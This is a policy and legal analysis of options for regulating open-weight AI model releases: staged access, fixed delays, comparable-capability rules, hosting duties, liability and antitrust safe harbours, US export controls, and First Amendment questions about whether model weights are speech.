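This kind of rule makes developers less likely to publish a dangerous model unknowingly. But a developer that sees an alarming result can still publish, and later fine-tuning methods may draw out abilities that the tests missed. OpenAI has asked Congress for a stricter rule, "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate is in practice a licence if developers may not release a model that fails it.

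### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines describes a route to open weights that a law could adopt:

1. Selected defenders use the model on the developer's servers to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it there, for instance to build tools that detect attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
4. The public gets hosted access, which the developer monitors for misuse.
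5. The developer publishes the weights.

The company would take the last step only when the evidence supports wider access, and it has not yet decided how much evidence is enough. *Beyond the Binary* likewise calls for "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated".

A law would have to specify who judges that evidence. If an official must approve each stage, the developer needs several licences instead of one. The law could instead let the developer decide and publish its reasons, or set a minimum length for each stage.

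Staged release lets a developer find problems while the model can still be withdrawn, but it does not prevent misuse after the last step. The third step is risky if researchers receive their own copies, as the LLaMA leak showed. Having them work on the developer's servers would be safer.

R Street's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that finding and patching software flaws is a more effective defence than tiered access. But the first stage of tiered access is largely meant to help defenders patch, so the two approaches conflict mainly when a developer gives too few defenders access.

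### A fixed delay

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, makes the main argument for short delays. The first model with a new ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of reproducing that ability falls fast, and a couple of years later a gaming computer may be enough. To keep a particular ability, such as help with engineering smallpox, permanently out of reach, a government would have to police ever smaller developers. Toner would rather use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences, and she supports limited restrictions that lengthen it.

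Under a 90-day rule, the developer would give defenders hosted access, tell the government, and wait 90 days. It could then publish the weights without anyone's approval. Google's Project Zero, which hunts for software flaws, also normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that a draft of the June 2026 order would have asked developers to share advanced models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The president reportedly worried that this would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, and the signed order cut the period to 30 days.

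The UK's AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber capability. If open developers kept up their pace, a 90-day wait would extend this adaptation buffer to roughly seven to ten months.

Defenders might waste the extra time. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Administrators have to test every patch, because a bad one can cause enormous disruption, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff for this. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools.

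Defenders also need to use the model during the delay. According to an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), they need "access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. A delay without hosted access would keep the new model from defenders as well as attackers.

The rule would therefore reduce the danger from flaws that people can patch in the time available. It would do much less about biological weapons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects that defending against an engineered pandemic virus would take years even in the best case.

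### Release once comparable models are public

A law could make a rule of the marginal-risk reasoning that Thinking Machines applied to its Inkling models. A regulator would keep a list of public models and their scores after hostile fine-tuning. A developer could then publish any model whose score in each dangerous field was no higher than the highest score listed for that field.

The rule would stop a release from adding a new dangerous ability, but it would not remove those that earlier releases had already made available. Even Thinking Machines considers the comparison insufficient by itself, and it also asked whether Inkling would make an existing ability easier to use.

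Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for relying on a similar comparison when it released gpt-oss. The baseline for that comparison changes over time, and OpenAI applied its own framework without outside oversight. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations. A regulator's list would provide outside oversight, but the baseline would still change.

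### Kimi K3 under both rules

The Chinese developer Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and GLM-5.2 step 11.

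Suppose that each rule bound Moonshot but not Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | 90-day delay | Comparable-capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot offers K3 | The clock starts | K3 is stronger than GLM-5.2, so Moonshot must wait |
| 27 July | Planned publication of the weights | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3, which CAISI ranks first among open-weight models in cyber capability | Not allowed | Allowed |
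| 14 October | Day 90 ends | Allowed from the next day | Already allowed |

The comparable-capability rule would allow K3's open release about seven weeks earlier than the delay would, because of another company's decision. If the rule also bound Z.ai, K3 could be released sooner under the delay. Like K3, GLM-5.3 is stronger than GLM-5.2, so neither developer could release its model openly before the other, and both models might stay closed indefinitely. Under the delay, K3 could be released openly in mid-October and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on 14 August, in mid-November.

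The rules also differ for weaker models. If a developer launched a model no stronger than GLM-5.2 on 16 July, the comparable-capability rule would let it publish the weights at once, while the delay would make it wait until October for little benefit. A legislature could avoid this by exempting comparable models from the delay.

Much would depend on how close "comparable" has to be. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, and UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. If regulators allowed a margin of ten percentage points for this uncertainty, Moonshot could have published K3 on schedule. But each new release would raise the baseline for the next, and five releases that used the full margin would take the best public score from 24 to 74 percent. Regulators could prevent this by measuring the margin from a fixed baseline.

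The evaluation also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks while Moonshot hosted it. Delaying the release of the weights does little good if attackers can freely use the hosted version, so the law would need to require working safeguards on that version during the delay.

### Is a delay only a short licence?

The developer cannot publish the model for 90 days, just as it could not while waiting for a licence. Critics can add that governments often extend temporary restrictions and that three months is a large part of a model's commercial life.

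If officials do nothing, a licence keeps the weights private, while a fixed 90-day delay lets the developer publish them on day 91. Under the delay, no official has to declare the model safe, so officials cannot refuse release for fear of blame. This also makes the delay a weaker safeguard, because even a model with alarming test results could be released on day 91 unless the government had a separate emergency power.

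This reply fails if an agency can extend the waiting period or reject a filing as incomplete, because it could then put off a release indefinitely. The law should also avoid restarting the waiting period after every change to the model. Otherwise a developer that repaired a safeguard on day 80 would have to wait until day 170, and might leave the fault unrepaired instead.

The June order provides no basis for a compulsory delay. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it disclaims any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

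### Duties on hosting sites

Another option the NTIA listed was to require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites or offer them only in certain cases. The government would publish a list of restricted models. Sites would block uploads that matched a listed model, remove altered copies when notified, and perhaps let approved researchers download the originals.

Under American copyright law, a site that promptly removes infringing files after a notice generally avoids liability for what its users uploaded. A similar rule for model weights would also need a quick appeal process, because a competitor could send false notices.

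Like a registration check at upload, the duty would hinder casual users more than determined attackers, who could use other sites. It would also make enforcement less haphazard than it was for the altered copies of GLM-5.3. But if officials had unlimited discretion over which weights to list, they would have much the same power as a licensing authority.

### Safe harbours from liability and antitrust law

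California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let developers submit models to private bodies for certification. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. For open-weight models, certification might require tests of hostile fine-tuning and a period of hosted access.

Suppose a developer estimates a 1 percent chance of a $500 million claim, an expected cost of $5 million. If $3 million of testing would earn full protection from liability, the developer has a financial reason to test but little reason to take precautions beyond those required. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other duties. A legislature could limit the protection to smaller harms, or let victims overcome it by proving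 that the developer ignored a known danger.

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect AI companies from antitrust claims but not from claims over harm their models cause. The leading American laboratories want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. In return, laboratories that claimed the protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

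In its brief, the institute attributes the popularity of Chinese models partly to irregular American releases, which software developers cannot plan around. Price is another reason, because any company with servers can sell access to a model whose weights are public, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The institute also cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). Its proposal is meant to reduce dependence on those models and to help laboratories warn each other of threats.

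Unlike the other rules, this one would push companies to publish. Only those that wanted antitrust protection would need to pass the evaluation, so Z.ai, or an American company that declined that protection, could publish as before. The evaluation would have to measure what users could do after altering the weights, or the schedule might add to the supply of dangerous models.

Under this trade, a laboratory that dislikes publishing might also be content for its open version to fail the safety evaluation, if it could then keep the antitrust protection without releasing anything. Congress could end the protection after repeated failures, but that would pressure evaluators to pass unsafe models.

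The antitrust exemption is disputed. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse". If laboratories can already share most threat information lawfully, the exemption would help them little, and few would publish weights to get it. It would matter more if they wanted to agree to delay releases, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products is a classic antitrust concern. They would not need such an agreement if the law imposed the delay on everyone.

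### The NTIA's advice and what became of it

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set out how a government could delay choosing among these rules and still be ready to act. Having found too little evidence either to restrict weights or to rule out doing so later, the agency recommended a cycle of three steps:

1. Collect evidence on what open and closed models can do, and on the harms and benefits of open ones.
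2. Compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk.
3. Act if the added risk substantially outweighs the added benefit.

The second step was meant to give early warning. Closed models usually gain an ability before open ones, so officials can watch them to learn what open models will soon do. The NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". It wanted officials to prepare possible responses to each risk, from limits on dangerous materials to a ban on publishing certain weights or a licence requirement. It cautioned against relying on model size alone, because Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights had beaten the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

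The government has since done much of the monitoring. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned the AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA had expected to test leading models, into CAISI, according to NIST, its parent agency. By August 2026 CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to CNAS (2026). CAISI has also measured how far such models trail the frontier, and in April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in cyber capability to a closed Anthropic model from February, a gap of only four months.

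This work has been vulnerable to politics. On 30 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the White House had removed two of the centre's leaders. CAISI did publish its results on Kimi K3 in July and later an assessment of GLM-5.3.

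The government has made less progress on thresholds and responses. The June order calls for a threshold for advanced cyber capability, but that threshold relies on a classified benchmark and triggers only voluntary review. Congress has not passed any measure that would take effect when a model crosses it. If open-weight models trail closed ones by as little as four months, a government that starts drafting a restriction when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability will probably finish after an open-weight model has it too.

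## Can export-control law stop a release?

Congress has not passed a law requiring licenses for open weights, but the Commerce Department already licenses exports, and uploading a model publicly makes it available abroad. Under current American rules, the department can probably control a model's weights while they are private, but not once anyone can download them. In June 2026 it used export law to cut off access to two closed Anthropic models within hours. No court appears to have decided whether the department could use the same power to stop a developer from publishing weights.

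### How the rules decide what is controlled

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most commercial goods, software and technology. Under *Part 734*, the regulations apply to every item in the United States, every item of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American technology. Unpublished model weights on a server in Virginia are therefore "subject to the EAR".

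That doesn't by itself mean the owner needs a licence to export it. The department puts sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and gives each kind a classification number, which helps determine the destinations that require a licence. Exporters can usually export other items without a licence. But the department can also require one because of who might use an item or what they might use it for. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can do this by sending a confidential letter to a single company. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

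An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". Releasing object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, is not a deemed export. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 734.15*, a release happens when inspecting an item reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or when people exchange it in speech or writing.

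Model weights don't fit neatly into export-control categories because nobody can read them the way an engineer reads a blueprint. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone a model's weights is probably still a release of technology, because the weights and architecture together make up the whole working model.

### The published exclusion

The regulations do not apply to most technology and software that is already public, so it needs no license under them. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified material as "published" when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through posting on a public website.

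Offering a model for download may not be enough to publish it in this sense, however. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that whether an open-weight model qualifies depends on its licence. If the licence forbids users from passing the model on, the developer may not have published it. A ban on military use is less of a problem, at least on the wording, because the test concerns who may share the model, not what they do with it.

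Suppose the department has told an American developer that it needs a licence to export a particular model's weights. The rules would then treat its options quite differently:

| What the developer does | Does it need the licence? |
|---|---|
| Copies the weights to its own office in London | Yes |
| Gives the weights to a foreign engineer in California | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Lets a customer in Canada use the model through an API | Disputed |
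| Sends the weights early to a foreign security company | Probably |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download and share | Probably not |

The first and last rows look absurd together. The developer is not allowed to send the weights to one colleague in London, but it can apparently post them for the whole world, including that colleague. Publishing the weights ends the control, even though the control was presumably meant to prevent publication.

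### Could the upload itself need a licence?

A government lawyer could try to avoid this circularity by focusing on the upload. The developer sends the files to a hosting site, perhaps on a foreign server, before the public can open the page. The weights are still unpublished during that transfer, so sending them abroad might count as an ordinary export.

The better reading of the exclusion is that publishing weights does not need a licence unless the regulations make an exception. The text treats posting on the internet as a means of publishing and does not require the material to have been public beforehand. It also covers manuscripts, datasets, algorithms and other "representation of knowledge" that people send to foreign editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, if they intend publication to follow. It would be strange to let someone send a draft to a foreign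 editor without a licence and then require one to publish it. An older official set of questions and answers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 734, Supp. 1* (2001), likewise put technology that "has been or will be published" under one heading.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally don't cover published software and technology, but they already make two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, which is why its publishers once had to email the government. Files for making a gun are also subject to the EAR if someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, and posting them can require a licence.

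US export controls generally exclude published software, but they still cover files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. That exception is a plausible model for controlling weights, which are also files that a machine can use directly to produce something dangerous. The Commerce Department wrote the exclusion as a regulation and could amend it to keep certain weights under control after publication, although requiring a licence to publish would face a First Amendment challenge.

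The exclusion also favours immediate publication over the staged releases that safety researchers recommend. Its list of recipients does not include commercial testers, so a developer that gives a foreign security company the weights two weeks early might need a licence, while one that publishes immediately would not. This matters only if the department has controlled the weights, and it has tried to control weights as a class only once.

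### The 2025 control on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department released BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion rule. It dealt mostly with chips, but it also created classification 4E091, the control list's first entry for model weights. The department's stated concerns included models that help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons or that support powerful cyberattacks.

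Classification 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any training after the first run. Exporting them to any country would have required a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception if they stored the weights securely. Officials would normally have refused licences to companies from anywhere else. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips that American export law controls.

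Published weights were exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* attributes this simply to the existing exclusion of published technology from the EAR. But the department also gave a policy reason, finding that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). This suggests that officials thought they could have required a licence for publication and chose not to. They never had to defend that view. The exemption also had little effect at the time, because no known open-weight model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

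Open models could also have loosened the control on closed ones. The rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open model, on the reasoning that a hostile government would not bother to obtain the weaker one. If a developer had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models would have risen from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶. This applied to developers in any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have raised the American threshold.

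How far the threshold would have moved depends on how officials measured a model's power, and the law firms describe this differently. WilmerHale says officials would have compared the operations used to train each model, while Perkins Coie says the benchmark was the number of operations needed to match the open model's performance. GLM-5 was trained with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to raise the threshold under WilmerHale's reading. Under Perkins Coie's reading, it could have raised the threshold if an ordinary developer would have needed, say, 2 × 10²⁶ operations to build an equally good model. Perkins Coie's version makes more sense because it accounts for better algorithms, but somebody would have had to estimate that figure for each new open release.

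Perkins Coie and ArentFox Schiff say that an open model a company had altered privately also stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent, whichever was higher. WilmerHale gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ operations and 10 percent. Even the lower thresholds would have exempted nearly all fine-tuning.

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, allied governments and American technology companies had objected that it would weaken competitiveness and innovation. The department told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. It also promised a replacement (WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*). A year later, officials became alarmed about a particular model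 but had no working classification for weights, so they used a letter instead.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either of two closed models or giving any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had warned that users might get around the models' safeguards.

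The order was directed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice. Late that evening it disabled both models for everyone worldwide, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

The letter relied on two provisions. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

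Critics objected to the use of both, mainly because a customer who sends questions to a hosted model never receives the model. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Members of Congress had also proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, and that bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had the power.

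The department could answer that hosted access lets foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that skilled programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code as a deemed export. That is a good reply when the users are foreigners in the United States. For users abroad, the department would still have to explain what item left the country.

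An export-control requirement might cover a model's answers. Harvard Law Review discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled product. Giving the user that answer would clearly be a release. But Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models and did not identify any controlled products of this kind.

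The order's geographic reach is also hard to justify, because the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries and the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department eased the restrictions by letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. On 30 June the department removed the licence requirement for both models. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, and their removal may have left the court with little to decide.

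According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein concluded that the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset but no coherent rules for using it. Anthropic did not object to the idea of such a power, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

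### What the order implies for open release

A similar letter covering the transfer of weights would have a firmer legal basis. Sending weights abroad means sending the model itself, so the dispute over hosted access would not arise. The department could probably bar an American developer from giving unpublished weights to a foreign partner if it had grounds for concern about the recipient or the technology.

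If the developer then decided to publish, its obvious defence would be the published exclusion, which requires unrestricted dissemination. That defence is much stronger for weights that anyone can download and share than for Anthropic's models, which customers could neither copy nor pass on. Harvard Law Review calls the exclusion "a plausible out" even for Anthropic, because so many people could use its models, but that seems doubtful given the limits on what customers could do.

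Few companies would want to rely on it after receiving a letter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, so an honest mistake about the law would not excuse the developer. Anthropic obeyed an order of doubtful legality within hours. A developer about to publish would have a further reason to wait, because it could not undo the upload. A letter might therefore block an American open release even if the department would eventually lose in court.

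Export-control law would be a much less predictable way to stop a release than the emergency orders in the July FRONTIER text, which include a definition of the danger, a right to a hearing and time limits. The department sent Anthropic its letter without warning, and the public learned the wording only when Bloomberg published it four days later. An open-weight developer would have no published threshold for judging whether its model could be blocked.

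Mayer Brown suggests that the department instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary class on the control list, so that developers would know in advance which models it covered. But unless the department also amended the published exclusion, this control, like any other, would stop applying once the weights were uploaded. Sanctions law would be hard to use instead because its main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars controls on "informational materials", and a developer could argue that published weights qualify.

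A letter, like an emergency order under FRONTIER, would achieve little once the weights were public, and the regulations would no longer apply to them. An article in Lawfare notes that the order against Anthropic had no effect on Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 the next day.

### Bills that would extend the controls

Two bills from 2024 would have filled gaps in the department's authority. The ENFORCE Act would have let the department control exports of covered AI systems, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*. Congress would thus have backed a control like 4E091, though not necessarily one on publication. The Future of Life Institute demanded that Congress close the loophole for open weights, which suggests that the institute did not think the bill already did so.

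The Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending in June 2026, deals with the dispute over hosted access. American Action Forum describes its purpose as restricting remote use of advanced chips, but according to Mayer Brown it would cover remote access to anything subject to the EAR. It would have little effect on open weights, because people who have downloaded a model do not need remote access to it.

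Senator Josh Hawley proposed a far broader restriction in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. Read literally, the import ban could apply to an American who downloads a Chinese open-weight model. The export ban could apply to an American developer that publishes an open-weight model, since people in China could download it. Such a developer would have to block users in China or not publish at all, and blocked users could still get the weights from someone else. Congress has not enacted the bill.

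### Where controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The difficulty is finding someone within reach of American law who can restrict what others do with the model.

Export controls on a model's answers are unlikely to stop an open-weight release. A Just Security article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers about military equipment. Each model answered straightforward questions in at least one category with information that export law probably controls. When a company hosts the model, the company is arguably the exporter of those answers. The article doesn't discuss open-weight models, but its reasoning is harder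 to apply to them. If someone in another country runs downloaded weights on their own computer, nobody in the United States sends the answer, so there may be no exporter to hold responsible.

Hosting sites and cloud companies are easier to regulate. Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could bind companies such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that this would push dangerous open models to less mainstream sources, which ordinary businesses would avoid. But the EAR would be an awkward basis for such a ban, because a site that hosts published weights is not exporting a controlled item. Congress would probably have to regulate hosting directly.

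Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment apply before anyone has trained a model. They can make it slower or more expensive for a foreign laboratory to train its next model, but they apply equally to laboratories that will publish their weights and those that will keep them private, and they do not affect the release of a finished model. According to another article in Just Security, controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays, but export controls are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when open releases spread new abilities so widely.

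## Would a licence to publish weights survive the First Amendment?

Whether a licensing law would survive depends largely on its wording. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. If courts treat weights as speech, they would probably strike down a law that let officials refuse releases at will, but they might well uphold a narrow one with clear criteria, deadlines and quick access to a judge. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government "a narrow path".

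No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about encryption programs, DVD copying and 3D-printed guns.

### Code as speech: Bernstein, Junger and Corley

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which then controlled exports of encryption, refused him permission to publish the program or a paper describing it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, but it declined to rule on object code. It also found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication, because officials had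 almost unlimited discretion and no binding deadline.

The opinion has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed its encryption rules before the rehearing, according to Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*. Other courts still cite it, and many programmers know it by the slogan "code is speech". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads it more narrowly. In his view, being code does not stop something from being speech, but a court must still ask whether the government is regulating what the code expresses or what it does.

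Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court sent the case back to the trial court without striking down the export rules that restricted such posting. It added that a judge should consider what a program can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

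A developer could persuade a court that weights are speech and still lose. Eric Corley published a magazine for hackers that posted a program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued under a copyright statute. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the statute was aimed at what the program did and only incidentally affected what it expressed. Atkinson and colleagues describe a similar result in the D.C. Circuit in 2022.

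In *Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that generated instructions to buy and sell currency futures, and it expected customers to follow them without thinking. The Second Circuit held that such instructions were not protected speech at all. An AI agent that breaks into a network without anyone reading its output resembles that software, unlike a chatbot whose answers people read and judge.

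### The litigation over printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. The State Department made the company take the files down in 2013, and the two settled in 2018. New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers, and the company sued.

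On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal of *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". She did not decide whether the gun files were purely functional. The company had grouped printer-ready files with design models and plain text about gun laws, and its complaint gave the judges too little detail to tell what each file expressed. It had declined the trial court's offer of a chance to add that detail.

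Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) presents the Third Circuit's ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection, since the court accepted that code can qualify. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a Richmond law journal, calls the ruling a "new obstacle". The second description seems more accurate for anyone publishing weights, because a program's function can now end a case in the Third Circuit before the government has to give its reasons, whereas under Junger function matters only when the judge weighs those reasons.

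The company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court in August to resolve this conflict. Blackman and Flores (2026) stress in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the files "do not self-execute", because printing a gun also takes software, hardware, materials and human judgement. Developers could say the same of weights, which do nothing until somebody runs them. But even a win for the company might settle little, since the Court could send the case back to be decided again under a different standard, as The Firearm Blog notes in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. If the Court declines the case, the Third Circuit's test will stand but won't bind courts in the rest of the country.

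Until then, a developer suing in the Third Circuit would need to explain what its weights express and to whom. A university laboratory that publishes weights with its code and data, so that other scientists can check its findings, has a better answer than a company that posts only the weights.

### Do weights express anything?

Rozenshtein argues that model weights generally do not count as speech. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but even a skilled engineer cannot read the billions of numbers in a model, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Weights do convey information about themselves, but he argues that this isn't enough. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the lock speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats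 sharing weights as conduct.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. The government could not ban a video game merely because its publisher sells it as object code, and a ban on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He thinks this seldom matters because most users reach models through hosted services. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win.

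Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view of language models. He separates the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. In a language model, those data encode a huge collection of human speech that people selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He compares selecting the training data to compiling an anthology, and relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that curating other people's speech is expressive, even when a platform does it with algorithms. He does not extend the argument to models of protein folding or the game of Go.

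Paradis is right that unreadability can't settle the question. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc, yet the First Amendment plainly protects the music. But somebody chose to record that music, whereas a general-purpose model produces answers that nobody chose. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein emphasize this difference in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, noting that ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which its engineers probably know nothing about. They would protect models as tools for expression, which the law protects less strongly than speech itself.

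Users may have rights of their own. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on Americans' right to receive information regardless of its source. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver Communist propaganda from abroad. Atkinson and colleagues reply that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have little or no right to hear it. Even if Barthold's argument is sound, it helps a developer of open weights less than a chatbot company, because people can receive a model's answers without having a copy of its weights. The argument would be stronger against a law that also blocked hosted access.

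The Supreme Court has given mixed signals. Its NetChoice ruling did not decide AI's status under the First Amendment, and *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* finds enough doubt in the justices' opinions to question whether the amendment will stop burdensome AI regulation.

A court taking a middle position might find that weights are mostly a tool but have some expressive uses. The First Amendment would then apply to a licence, but weights would get less protection than a newspaper.

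### Is a licence a prior restraint?

American courts are more hostile to stopping speech in advance than to punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close scandalous newspapers as public nuisances. The Court said the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints on publication in advance, but it allowed a few exceptions, such as a ban on printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

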